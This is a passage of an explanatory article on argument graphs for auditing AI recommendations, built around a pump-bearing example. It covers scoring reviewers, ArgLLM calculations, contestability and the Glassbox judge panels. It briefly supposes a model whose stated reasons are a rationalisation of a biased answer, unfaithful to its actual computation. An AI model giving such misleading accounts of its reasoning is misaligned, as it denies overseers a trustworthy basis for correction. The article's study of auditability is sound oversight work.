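# Argument graphs for checking AI recommendations: evidence, contradictions, missing hypotheses, and whether people can audit them

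## What an argument graph shows and what it means to audit one

An argument graph, or argument map, is a diagram of the reasons for and against a conclusion. Each node holds one statement. A line between two nodes, called an edge, shows whether one statement counts in favour of the other (a support edge) or against it (an attack edge). Lawyers, philosophers and designers have drawn such diagrams for more than a century. Researchers now have large language models draw them too, so that someone who gets a recommendation from an AI system can go through the reasons one by one instead of reading several paragraphs of fluent prose.

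Argument graphs are meant to help people catch mistakes in AI recommendations. Experiments have to test whether they do, and the results are easy to misread because "mistake" covers several things that have little in common, and because a reviewer can score perfectly on one measure and still be useless.

### A pump and its bearing

Suppose an AI assistant recommends that a factory's maintenance crew replace a pump bearing, and it gives its reasons as a graph with four nodes.

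| Node | Statement | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | The crew should replace the pump's bearing | the recommendation | none |
| V | Vibration at the bearing has risen for three weeks | supports R | vibration log |
| F | The pump vibrated like this two years ago, and its bearing turned out to be worn | supports R | old work order |
| T | The bearing's temperature is normal | attacks R | temperature sensor |

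T counts against R because a failing bearing often runs hot. The graph omits another possible cause of the vibration, a misaligned shaft between the motor and the pump. A new bearing would not fix the misalignment and would wear out early because of it, which may be what happened two years ago.

The last column of the table matters as much as the edges. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that records what a software agent does during a session and builds a graph linking the agent's conclusions to the files, commands and checks behind them. The tool keeps the records separate from the interpretation of them. An ordinary program copies and indexes the records, then a language model groups them and draws the edges. In the pump example, the vibration log is a record, but the edge from V to R is somebody's opinion that the log bears on the repair. The paper also distinguishes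 visibility from auditability, since a crew could have every sensor reading on a screen and still not know which ones the recommendation rests on.

Other designs add more information to the graph. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) adds explicit assumptions and a history of each fragment, including the version of the model that drafted it and the person who approved it. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) includes links that show when newer evidence has replaced older evidence, and separate links for claims that depend on other claims. Some systems also give every statement a number and use these numbers to calculate how strong the conclusion is.

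### Where the diagrams come from

The American legal scholar John Henry Wigmore diagrammed arguments as trees 37 years before the philosopher Monroe Beardsley, whom textbooks often credit with the idea for his work in 1950 (Goodwin, 2000, *Wigmore's Chart Method*). Wigmore wanted to help lawyers handle the mass of evidence at a trial. In his charts, an upward arrow marks support, and an arrow with a circle on it marks refutation. A triangle off to the side marks what he called an explanation, a fact that takes away the force of the evidence without disputing it. One of his charts concerns a man named Umilian, who was on trial for murder. Umilian had a motive, since the victim had tried to stop his wedding by falsely accusing him of bigamy. The fact that the wedding went ahead is an explanation in Wigmore's sense, because Umilian's anger may then have faded. The misaligned shaft is also an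 explanation, since it doesn't dispute any of the vibration readings.

At a trial, the opposing lawyer has every reason to put the triangle on the chart. The pump has no opposing lawyer.

Wigmore held that a chart shows how the person drawing it actually reasons, and wrote that it "need not show us what our belief ought to be". Goodwin describes one nearly mechanical check that a chart allows, which is to look along the bottom and see whether every line of argument ends in testimony or in something the court could inspect. The pump graph passes this check because V, F and T all have sources.

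The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) supplied the vocabulary that most later systems borrow. Verheij's *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (2009) explains the model's six elements with Toulmin's own example. The claim is that Harry is a British subject. The datum, which later writers often call the grounds, is that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the general rule connecting the two, that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The backing is what justifies the warrant, here the nationality statutes. The qualifier, "presumably", indicates how strong the inference is, and the rebuttal gives the circumstances in which the warrant would not apply, such as both of Harry's parents being aliens.

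Computer versions tend to simplify Toulmin's scheme. Dstl's *The Toulmin pattern*, from Britain's defence research laboratory, has data, warrant and qualifier supporting the claim, backing supporting the warrant, and rebuttal contradicting the claim. But a rebuttal can attack the step to the claim without contradicting the claim itself. Harry's foreign parents remove the reason for thinking he is British without proving that he is not. Likewise, the shaft could be misaligned and the bearing still worn. Toulmin's roles are still in use. The chat system of Nowak, Bickov and colleagues (2026), in *Glassbox*, can draw an answer's reasons as a Toulmin map, and *GroundWork* (2026) bases its edges between pieces of documents on the same scheme.

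Another tradition starts from a question rather than a claim. Kunz and Rittel (1970), in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*, proposed the issue-based information system (IBIS) with political planning in mind, according to the abstract that CogNexus reprints. People using IBIS write down an issue, alternative positions on it, and the arguments for and against each. Noble and Rittel (1988), in *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design*, hoped that wider participation would reveal difficulties the designer had missed, and that observers could later trace how a decision was made. The program gIBIS displayed these maps on a computer; Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, count it among the early systems that let people navigate reasoning as a graph. An IBIS map of the pump would have "Why is it vibrating?" at the top, with "worn bearing" as one position underneath. If that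 were the only position, the map would look unfinished, even though the same statement would look like a conclusion at the top of a tree of reasons.

### What can be wrong with the graph

The simplest defect is a false statement. V might be false because the log shows no rise, or because the readings come from the neighboring pump. An auditor can check for both errors by opening the log.

A bad inference is harder to see, since every statement involved can be true. Suppose the old work order lists lack of grease as the cause of the earlier fault, and the crew greased the present bearing last week. F is still true, but the edge from F to R is now very weak. Qian and Ge give an example from machine learning in which an AI agent reports that its new method scores 58.1 on a test and the older method 52.3, a gain of 5.8 points. Both scores are correct, but they come from different versions of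 the test, so the difference between them doesn't measure improvement. A reviewer who reran the new method would get 58.1 again and be wrongly reassured.

Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true. If another node contained the claim that the pump was switched off for the whole of the past three weeks, that node or V would have to be rejected. The attack edge marks T as evidence against a worn bearing, but T contradicts nothing in the graph, because a worn bearing can run cool for a while. The number of attack edges therefore does not show whether a graph contains a contradiction, since one can exist without any edge marking it.

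An omitted step is a premise or inference that the argument needs but the graph leaves out. For example, an edge directly from vibration (V) to repair (R) omits the claim that the bearing is worn. It also omits the warrant for that claim, which might be "on pumps of this type, such vibration usually comes from the bearing". A careful reader can find this gap by asking how V supports R.

The misaligned shaft is a missing hypothesis, and a reader will not find it by following the edges. The argument for R could have every step written out and every statement true, and still contain nothing that leads to the shaft. The reader has to get the idea from elsewhere, such as experience, a checklist or a colleague. Adding the omitted step might help a little, since the word "usually" in the warrant could prompt the reader to ask what else causes such vibration, but this is conjecture.

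Experiments cover these defects unevenly. Wang and colleagues had a language model draw graphs defending 60 wrong answers to reasoning puzzles. Two people inspected the graphs and found false or invented evidence in 26, wrong conclusions from valid evidence in 30, and a crucial piece of evidence left out in 10. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, used nine types of planted error in school mathematics, including a contradictory step and a missing step. Neither classification includes missing hypotheses. These could hardly arise in either task, because the puzzles came with a fixed list of answers and the sums had one right result, but they can arise when diagnosing a pump, where there is no fixed list of possible causes.

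### What to compare it with

Auditing a graph means comparing it with something else, most directly its sources. For example, an auditor can check whether the log shows the rise stated in V and whether the work order is for this pump. Qian and Ge warn that a claim can lose its context when it is added to a graph and that a link can lead to the wrong evidence. Anyone with access to the documents can check for both problems.

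An auditor may also ask whether the graph matches the assistant's stated reasons. The assistant has probably written an explanation in text, perhaps a chain of thought, which is its reasoning written out step by step. If another program turned that text into the graph, it may have changed "this could be the bearing" to "this is the bearing". *GroundWork* addresses the same risk for graphs that a program extracts from documents. Users judge extraction errors in a separate layer, and the extracted graph stays unchanged so that others can see what the program extracted.

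The hardest comparison is with the computation that produced the answer. Perhaps the assistant recommended a new bearing because most of the work orders it learned from end with a new bearing, and V and F came afterwards as a respectable justification. The graph would look exactly the same. Nowak and colleagues concede this for their own system, whose maps render the model's stated reasoning and not its internal computation. The degree to which stated reasons match what actually produced the answer is their faithfulness, and reading cannot establish it. An experiment might. Take the vibration log out of the input and ask again: if the recommendation survives, then either V did no work or F was enough without it, and a second trial without F would help to tell which. Records of the kind that Kim and colleagues collect can rule some stories out, because an agent that never opened the vibration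 log cannot have read it. What went on inside the model stays out of sight. (Where a system calculates its answer from the graph itself, the question changes, since part of the computation is then on display.)

A graph that passes one of these comparisons can fail another. For example, it can reproduce the model's stated reasons exactly even though those reasons misquote the log. A graph can also pass all of the comparisons and still omit the shaft, if neither the sources nor the explanation mentions it and it played no part in the model's reasoning.

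### How to score a reviewer

To measure how well people audit, experimenters need graphs they already know to be sound or faulty, and they usually create the faulty ones by planting errors. Detection is the share of faulty graphs that a reviewer flags. Error localisation is stricter because the reviewer must identify the wrong step. A false alarm is an error flagged in correct reasoning, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound graphs that the reviewer flags.

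Detection means nothing without false alarms beside it. Imagine 100 recommendations, 10 of them with a faulty argument.

| Reviewer | Faulty graphs flagged (of 10) | Sound graphs flagged (of 90) | Detection | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 5 | 45 | 50% | 50% |
| Reads with care | 8 | 9 | 80% | 10% |

The reviewer who flags everything catches every faulty graph, but the crew learns nothing from the flags, because a flagged graph still has a 10% chance of being faulty, the same as any other graph. That chance rises to 8 in 17, or 47%, when the careful reader flags a graph, and falls to 2 in 83, or about 2%, when the careful reader lets one through.

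Software reviewers face the same arithmetic. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, planted structural defects in argument graphs, such as links to nodes that do not exist or statements that support each other in a circle. A language model caught nearly all of them. It also objected to 11 of the 112 graphs that were correct. At that rate, in a pile like the one above, close to half of its objections would fall on sound graphs. (For defects of this purely formal kind, a simple checking program made no errors at all and took about a millisecond.)

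The mix of sound and faulty items also affects how much accuracy scores reveal. Each participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues judged ten explanations, nine of them wrong, so someone who marked all ten wrong without reading them would have been right 90% of the time. The experimenters also asked participants to identify the faulty step, which that strategy cannot do, so the localisation scores are more informative. Qian and Ge want future tests to include error-free controls and to report false alarms separately.

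The crew's final decision about the bearing needs to be measured separately from its reasoning, because a technician may spot the bad inference from F and still be right to replace the bearing. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that people follow, and wrongful rejection is the share of its right recommendations that they reject. Wang and colleagues call these over-trust and under-trust, while *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the terms over-reliance and under-reliance. Wang and colleagues also count error correction, which requires rejecting the wrong answer *and* choosing the right one. A crew that rejects a wrong recommendation to replace the bearing but then replaces the motor, which is also wrong, has avoided overreliance without correcting the error.

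Measured rates of over-reliance can depend on how the term is defined. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person starts with the right decision and gives it up for the AI's wrong one. This excludes a technician who wrongly suspected the bearing from the start and whose suspicion the assistant confirmed, whereas the looser definition includes any acceptance of wrong AI advice.

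*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why a study must measure how often people follow wrong advice as well as right advice. Its experiment did not use argument graphs. The 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications, and some of them also saw the system's separate assessment of each source. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement did not indicate correctness. People who saw agreement followed the advice more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, so counting only how often they accepted good advice would have shown an improvement. Seeing disagreement did not change people's decisions. In the pump graph, V and F agree in much the same way, and T is the kind of disagreement that had no effect on these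 participants' decisions.

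## Argumentative language models: graphs that calculate the answer

In the pump example, the assistant arrived at its recommendation somehow, and the graph then set out reasons for it. An argumentative language model, or ArgLLM, reverses this order. The model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each one, and an ordinary program then calculates from the scores whether to accept the claim. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues introduced the method in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024). They wanted an explanation that produces the answer, and a way for users to correct the answer by correcting the graph.

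Most experiments on this method measure how often real argument graphs give the right answer, without having anyone audit the graphs.

### From a claim to a verdict

The method handles claims that are either true or false. It prompts the language model for one short argument supporting the claim and, separately, for one attacking it. The model may decline if it finds no convincing argument. This produces a tree of depth 1, with the claim at the root and the two arguments below it. For a tree of depth 2, the model also writes a supporting and an attacking argument for each of those two arguments, giving seven nodes including the claim.

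The model then gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. The claim can start at a neutral 0.5, or the model can score it too. This choice affects accuracy more than the depth of the tree does.

The scored tree is an example of a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). "Bipolar" refers to the two opposite kinds of edge, and "quantitative" to the scores. Formally, a QBAF consists of four things:

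- a finite set of arguments, A
- an attack relation R⁻, which is a set of pairs (x, y) meaning that x attacks y
- a support relation R⁺, defined in the same way, which has no pair in common with R⁻
- a function τ that gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1

A separate rule, called a gradual semantics, turns the base scores into strengths, which also lie between 0 and 1. Freedman and colleagues mainly use a rule called DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It works from the bottom of the tree upwards, because an argument's strength depends on the strengths of the arguments below it. For each argument, the program combines the strengths of all the supporters into one number, and those of all the attackers into another. If the strengths are v₁ to vₙ, the combined number is

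F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

or 0 if there are none. An argument with base score v₀, combined support s and combined attack a then has the strength

v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (s − a), if s is larger than a

v₀ − v₀ × (a − s), if a is larger than s

v₀, if they are equal.

For example, if s exceeds a by 0.3, the strength moves 30% of the way from the base score to 1. If a exceeds s by 0.3, it moves 30% of the way from the base score to 0.

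Finally, the program compares the claim's strength with 0.5. Freedman and colleagues accept a claim only if its strength is above 0.5, whereas *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a later version that combines several models, also accepts a claim at exactly 0.5. The difference matters when a claim starts at 0.5 and its support and attack are equal.

### The pump in numbers

Suppose the recommendation R starts at 0.5, and the model scores the vibration log (V) at 0.8, the old work order (F) at 0.5 and the normal temperature (T) at 0.6. (The original ArgLLM would write only one supporter, but the formula takes any number.) The combined support from V and F is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the attack from T is 0.6. Support exceeds attack by 0.3, so the strength of R is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65, and the answer is to replace the bearing.

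A technician adds the misaligned shaft as a second attacker of R, with a score of 0.9. The combined attack rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.96, which is 0.06 more than the support. R's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.47, and the verdict reverses. The following table shows some other changes.

| Graph | Support | Attack | Strength of R | Replace the bearing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, F and T | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.65 | yes |
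| V removed | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.45 | no |
| F removed | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes |
| Shaft added at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.47 | no |
| Shaft added at 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.51 | yes |
| Shaft added at 0.9, V listed twice | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.51 | yes |
| Shaft added at 0.9, R starts at 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.66 | yes |

Small differences in judgment can change the verdict. If a technician gives the shaft 0.7 instead of 0.9, the original recommendation returns. The same happens if the model lists the vibration twice in different words, because the formula counts every node as separate evidence.

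The strength of R also depends on where the technician attaches the shaft argument. A misaligned shaft weakens the step from V to R, but edges in a QBAF cannot attack other edges. Attaching the argument to V instead of R happens to give 0.47 again, although nobody disputes the vibration readings. But the shaft may also explain the fault two years ago, and if the argument attacks both V and F, the strength of R drops to 0.26.

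The technician could also leave the shaft out and lower V's score. This is legitimate because the scoring prompt covers both how well an argument supports the statement above it and whether the argument is true. But because a single number combines the two, someone who sees 0.5 beside F cannot tell whether the score reflects doubt about the work order or about the old fault's relevance to the new one.

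### Accuracy

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim needs several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. They compared the graphs with asking the model directly, asking it for a confidence score, and asking it to reason in a chain of thought. They used seven language models on all three sets and an eighth, GPT-4o, on MedClaim only. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than those of late 2026, so the comparison between methods is more useful than the absolute figures. The next table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for four of the models.

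| Claims | Model | Direct question | Chain of thought | Graph, claim at 0.5, depth 1 / 2 | Graph, model scores claim, depth 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim | Mixtral | 77 | 76 | 72 / 72 | 81 / 78 |
| TruthfulClaim | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 70 | 74 | 60 / 64 | 73 / 72 |
| TruthfulClaim | GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 74 / 78 | 81 / 81 |
| StrategyClaim | Mixtral | 68 | 64 | 62 / 66 | 68 / 70 |
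| StrategyClaim | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73 | 72 | 56 / 57 | 70 / 67 |
| StrategyClaim | GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 66 / 67 | 74 / 75 |
| MedClaim | Mixtral | 60 | 61 | 59 / 56 | 61 / 63 |
| MedClaim | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67 | 67 | 56 / 55 | 57 / 57 |
| MedClaim | GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 62 / 65 | 71 / 71 |
| MedClaim | GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 74 / 76 | 83 / 80 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain of thought, which is fair for the version in which the model also scores the claim. In six of the 22 combinations of model and dataset, some version of the graph beat all three alternatives, mostly by one or two points. With 500 claims, each percentage is uncertain by about four points either way. Four of the six were with Mistral or Mixtral, the two models the researchers used to choose their prompts, although they chose the other methods' prompts in the same way.

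The version that starts the claim at 0.5 did worse. Its verdict depends only on the arguments, so its graph explains the most. In 18 of the 22 combinations, it was less accurate than asking the model directly, even at its better depth. GPT-4o answered 85% of the medical claims correctly when asked directly, and 76% when the verdict depended only on the arguments. Much of what lets the model answer correctly is evidently missing from the arguments and their scores.

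Two reasoning models from 2025 gave similar results. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) adapted the ArgLLM to recommend treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. With gpt-oss-20b, the best graph version matched the correct label for 86.8% of patient-treatment combinations, compared with 87.8% for the model alone. With Qwen3-30B, the figures were 86.2% and 86.3%. The graphs ranked the treatments slightly better but needed at least three times as much output from the model. This time, having the model score the root slightly reduced how often the graphs matched the correct label.

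### Several models, and retrieved documents

A single model may miss the argument that matters. Ng and colleagues therefore had three small models each write a tree for the same claim, with up to three arguments under each node. Their system, MArgE, then merges the trees, either keeping every argument or combining those that a separate program rates as similar in meaning. A stronger model, GPT-4o mini, scores the arguments for relevance, factuality and ambiguity, and DF-QuAD uses those scores to calculate the answer.

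| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three small models alone | 71.0% | 65.2% | 60.2% |
| MArgE, claim at 0.5, depth 1 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| MArgE, GPT-4o mini scores the claim, depth 2 | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

Merging the arguments helped on StrategyClaim, but the largest gain, about 13 percentage points on average, came from having GPT-4o mini score the claim as well as the arguments. The graph doesn't account for all of that gain, since GPT-4o mini does nearly as well or better without one. Combining similar arguments, which should prevent the double counting in the pump example, lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average.

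Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with a debate, in which two models argue opposite sides and GPT-4o mini decides which side is right. The debate's accuracy varied a lot depending on which model argued which side. With Llama and Phi on TruthfulClaim, it ranged from 59% to 84%, while MArgE scored about 82%.

Other versions give the models documents to work from. *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) uses graphs to predict future events. Some of its agents turn retrieved passages directly into arguments, while others have a language model write arguments from the passages. A program then merges the agents' trees and, where similar arguments overlap, takes either their average or their highest score. Combining agents, especially three, could improve the forecasts.

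*ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) retrieves five or ten passages about a claim and asks a language model whether each one supports it, contradicts it or is irrelevant. The model also marks which passages support or contradict each other, but it writes no arguments itself. With ten passages and GPT-4.1 mini, the system judged 89.8% of a set of public health claims correctly. The model alone got 83.8%, and the usual method of pasting the passages into the prompt got 67.0%, apparently because irrelevant or contradictory passages misled the model. *ArgRAG*'s result is the strongest for graphs in this line of work. But if the model marks every passage as irrelevant, the system just asks the model for its answer, without using a graph.

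ArgRAG gives every passage a base score of 0.5, whatever its source. Zhu and colleagues also tried using the search engine's relevance scores as base scores, but the results were worse. One of their two datasets draws its evidence from Reddit discussions, so a careless comment has the same base score as a well-informed one until a user changes it.

ArgRAG uses a different formula, the quadratic energy semantics, which adds up the strengths of the supporters and subtracts those of the attackers to get a total, E. If E is positive, the formula moves the base score the fraction E² / (1 + E²) of the way up to 1. If E is negative, it moves the score the same fraction of the way down to 0. The pump gets 0.66 without the shaft and 0.48 with it, so the verdicts are the same as before. But the two formulas can disagree. If a claim starts at 0.5 with two supporters at 0.5 and one attacker at 0.8, DF-QuAD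 gives 0.475 and rejects it, while quadratic energy gives 0.52 and accepts it. Both Freedman and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues found little difference in accuracy between the formulas, but the choice of formula can still change the particular verdict that someone is disputing.

### What the graph explains

Freedman and colleagues call their graphs faithful explanations, and in one sense they undoubtedly are. The program uses only the edges and the scores, so anyone can repeat the calculation by hand and get the same verdict. With the maps that Nowak and colleagues draw, the crew would have to run the assistant again without the vibration log to find out whether it mattered. With these graphs, they can delete V, and the table above shows that this reverses the verdict, while deleting F changes nothing.

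But the arguments and base scores still come from an opaque model. It may have given V 0.8 because it weighed the vibration evidence sensibly, or because a bias towards new bearings, picked up from old work orders, led it to score anything in favour of R generously. If the cause was bias, the verdict would still follow faithfully from the scores, but the scores would be a rationalisation.

The problem is worse when the model scores the claim too, because that score is the model's own answer, with no argument to support it. Freedman and colleagues illustrate their method with the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. Mixtral answered "false" both directly and with a chain of thought, whereas the graph gave the claim a strength of 0.75, with a supporter at 0.85 and an attacker at 0.70. DF-QuAD gives that result only if the claim started at about 0.71. From a neutral start of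 0.5, the same two arguments would have given 0.575. Most of the apparent confidence in this example therefore comes from the starting score, which the graph doesn't explain.

Better scores might help, but it isn't obvious how to get them. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) compares asking the model for a score with more elaborate methods, such as sampling several answers and measuring how closely they agree in meaning. Asking for a score worked best, though the models were small and each experiment ran only once.

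The calculation is also more repeatable than the generation of the graph. Freedman and colleagues ran their models at a setting that makes the output vary, so asking the same question again can produce different arguments and scores, and possibly a different verdict.

### Contesting a verdict

The other claim for ArgLLMs is that they make decisions contestable, meaning a user can dispute a step in the reasoning and reliably change the result. Freedman and colleagues call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attack edges, and "con" if the number is odd. An attacker of an attacker is therefore pro. They prove that under DF-QuAD, adding a pro argument or raising the base score of an existing one never lowers the claim's strength, and doing the same with a con argument never increases it.

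In one example from the paper, the system wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. The argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 reversed the verdict.

No comparable guarantee exists when you just tell a chatbot that it is wrong. But this guarantee covers only the direction of any change, so an objection may change nothing, and even a good one may not reverse the verdict. In the last row of the pump table, R starts at 0.7. Even if the technician raised the shaft's score to 1 or added ten more attackers of R, R's strength would not fall below 0.63, because the combined attack cannot exceed 1 and the support is already 0.9. To reverse the verdict, the technician has to challenge V, F or the model's score for R itself. So verdicts from the version that gave better answers in the original tests can also be harder to overturn.

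*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a website for contesting graphs in this way. Users see the tree, move a slider to change an argument's score, and press a button to add a supporting or attacking argument. They can also upload a PDF for the model to draw on, or type new information into a chat for the system to turn into arguments. Trees have at most two levels below the claim, to avoid overloading users. The paper describes a working prototype and reports no user study.

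A user can calculate from the formula which scores are worth checking. In the original pump graph, where R is 0.65, any one of these changes reverses the verdict: V falling below 0.2, T rising above 0.9, or R's own base score falling below about 0.29. No change to F alone is enough. Near the current scores, a 0.1 increase in T lowers R by 0.05, while the same increase in V raises R by 0.025, and in F by only 0.01. A technician who is short of time should probably check the temperature sensor first.

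*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) automates a related search for graphs whose edges also have weights. The user specifies how strong the claim should be. The algorithm estimates how much each edge affects the claim, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats until the claim reaches that strength. Earlier researchers studied how to reach a desired strength by changing base scores. Yin and colleagues show that their algorithm works on artificial graphs, including large ones, but they did not test it with users.

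Such a search covers only what the graph already contains, so it cannot suggest the misaligned shaft if nobody has added it. Experiments with fault trees have found that people, too, easily overlook explanations that a display leaves out. The search can also produce wrong verdicts as easily as right ones. A manager who doesn't want to pay for a bearing can ask for a strength of 0.4 and get a list of changes that would achieve it. Contestability lets users change the system's verdicts, which improves them only if users are right more often than the system.

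In ArgLLMs, a correction applies only to the case at hand, so the same mistake can recur with the next pump. ArgEval, the system that Dejl and colleagues propose for tumour treatments, instead uses clinical guidelines to build one general graph for each treatment. For each patient, a program removes the arguments that don't apply. A correction to the general graph affects every later patient to whom the corrected argument applies.

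To demonstrate this, they chose a version with moderate accuracy and corrected its recommendations for a single patient. The system had ranked high-dose radiotherapy and surgery above a more suitable drug. They adjusted the scores for and against the high dose. The general graph contained the right objections to surgery, but the system had failed to recognise that they applied to a tumour in the thalamus, so the researchers clarified the description of the patient data it was supposed to extract. After these changes, the system's agreement with the correct labels across all patients rose from 80% to 88%.

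This is an impressive gain from one case, but the researchers knew the correct labels when they made the changes. The experiment shows what a well-informed correction can do, but gives little evidence about whether a doctor would find it. A mistaken correction would presumably spread to other patients just as efficiently. Nobody could have spotted the surgery error as a bad score on the patient's graph, because the relevant objections had dropped out before the calculation.

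### Do readers follow the same logic?

To contest a graph sensibly, people need some idea of how changing one part affects the rest. Suppose the technician discovers that the temperature sensor is broken and adds this as an attacker of T, with a score of 0.9. The strength of T falls from 0.6 to 0.06, and R rises from 0.65 to 0.92. This effect, in which an argument recovers when something defeats its attacker, is called reinstatement.

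Petrović, Teovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Human Compliance with Normative Principles in Argumentation*, tested whether lay readers reason in this way and whether drawing the graph helps. They gave 1,048 people in Britain and the United States three short arguments that the researchers had written. In one version, A says that it won't rain today, B says that it will because of all the clouds, and C says that those clouds are cumulus and do not produce rain. The other version was about natural and laboratory-made water, to test whether a preference for natural things would distort people's judgment. Some participants also saw a graph with arrows from C to B and from B to A, but no scores or support edges. Everyone rated each argument's strength from 1 to 5.

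The researchers counted participants as following reinstatement if they rated A higher than B, and C at least as high as A. Between 10.3% and 16.5% of participants in each group met this criterion. Ratings chosen at random would meet it 16% of the time. The graph made no significant difference. For the rain arguments, the average ratings of A, B and C were 2.30, 3.16 and 4.14 without the graph, and 2.34, 3.17 and 4.12 with it.

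The participants did much better on the simpler principle that an argument nobody attacks should be stronger than one under attack. Between 44.4% and 69.8% followed it. Fewer did so when the arguments were about water, and the graph again had no significant effect.

This doesn't necessarily mean people reject reinstatement. The averages show a consistent pattern, with A lowest. Petrović and colleagues suggest that people may have marked A down because it is a bare claim, whereas B and C give reasons. DF-QuAD can produce the same ranking. Let A, B and C have base scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. Without C, the strength of A is 0.08. With C, A partly recovers, to 0.14, but remains below B, which is at 0.30. A participant who reasoned this way would have failed the test. A better test would show people A first, then B, then C, and see whether their rating of A falls and recovers. Petrović and colleagues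 plan to do this, following an earlier experiment by Rahwan and colleagues that tracked ratings of A in the same way.

The finding about the graph is easier to interpret, but it also has limits. Each participant saw only one set of arguments, a technical error left the groups very unequal in size (from 116 to 400 people), and the whole task took 100 seconds on average. A 2022 experiment by Vesic, Yun and Teovanović, who all worked on the later study too, found that a graph did help people follow principles of this kind. Its participants completed a tutorial and several tasks before rating the arguments, so people may need to learn what an attack edge means before a graph helps them.

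## Glassbox: graphs written beside the answer and checked by other models

ArgLLMs handle only true-or-false claims, but most people who ask an AI system for advice ask open questions and expect an answer in prose. Glassbox, which Nowak and colleagues presented in November 2026, is a chat system for such questions. The model writes a reply with an argument graph beside it, a panel of other models checks the graph, and the user can then dispute it. But since the model still writes the answer itself, the graph may have little to do with how the model reached that answer.

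### Four kinds of map

Glassbox can draw four kinds of argument map, which are Toulmin maps, QBAFs, propositional maps and Bayesian maps. A propositional map consists of logical formulas, with a named rule of inference for each step. A Bayesian map starts from prior probabilities and derives other probabilities from them. In automatic mode, a selector chooses the kind of map that suits the question, or no map, and gives its reason.

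Only QBAFs and Bayesian maps contain numbers, and users can edit only these two. An ordinary program calculates the strengths in them. Readers of the other two kinds of map have to judge the strength of the case from the structure.

The choice also affects which gaps a reader is likely to notice. A Toulmin map of the pump would have one slot for the warrant (such vibration usually comes from the bearing) and another for a rebuttal (the shaft may be misaligned), so a reader could see if either was empty. A QBAF has no such slots, which makes a missing argument easier to overlook.

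### Judges and repairs

When the model finishes a map, Glassbox pauses the reply and sends the draft map to the judges, which are also language models, before showing it. Each judge votes to pass or fail the map on syntax, validity, readability, contrastivity (roughly, whether it explains why this answer and not another), completeness and calibration. A map needs more than half the votes to pass. If it fails, the model that drew it repairs it using the judges' comments, and the judges vote again. A slider sets how much checking Glassbox does.

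| Level | Judges | Repairs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 3 | 2 |
| High | 5 | 2 |
| Max | 7 | 3 |

If every repair fails, Glassbox shows the last version of the map anyway. The judges' votes and comments are in a separate view that opens with a button. A hurried user might not open it, and might read a map the judges rejected three times as if it had passed.

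A pass is not strong evidence either, because a flawed map gets several chances. Suppose a panel passes 20% of maps with a certain flaw, repairs never fix this flaw, and each vote is independent. At the medium level, with three attempts, 49% of these maps would eventually pass (1 − 0.8³). Repairs presumably fix many flaws, but the ones that survive will tend to be those the judges are bad at detecting.

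Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The standard was the majority view of 100 people. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

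n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

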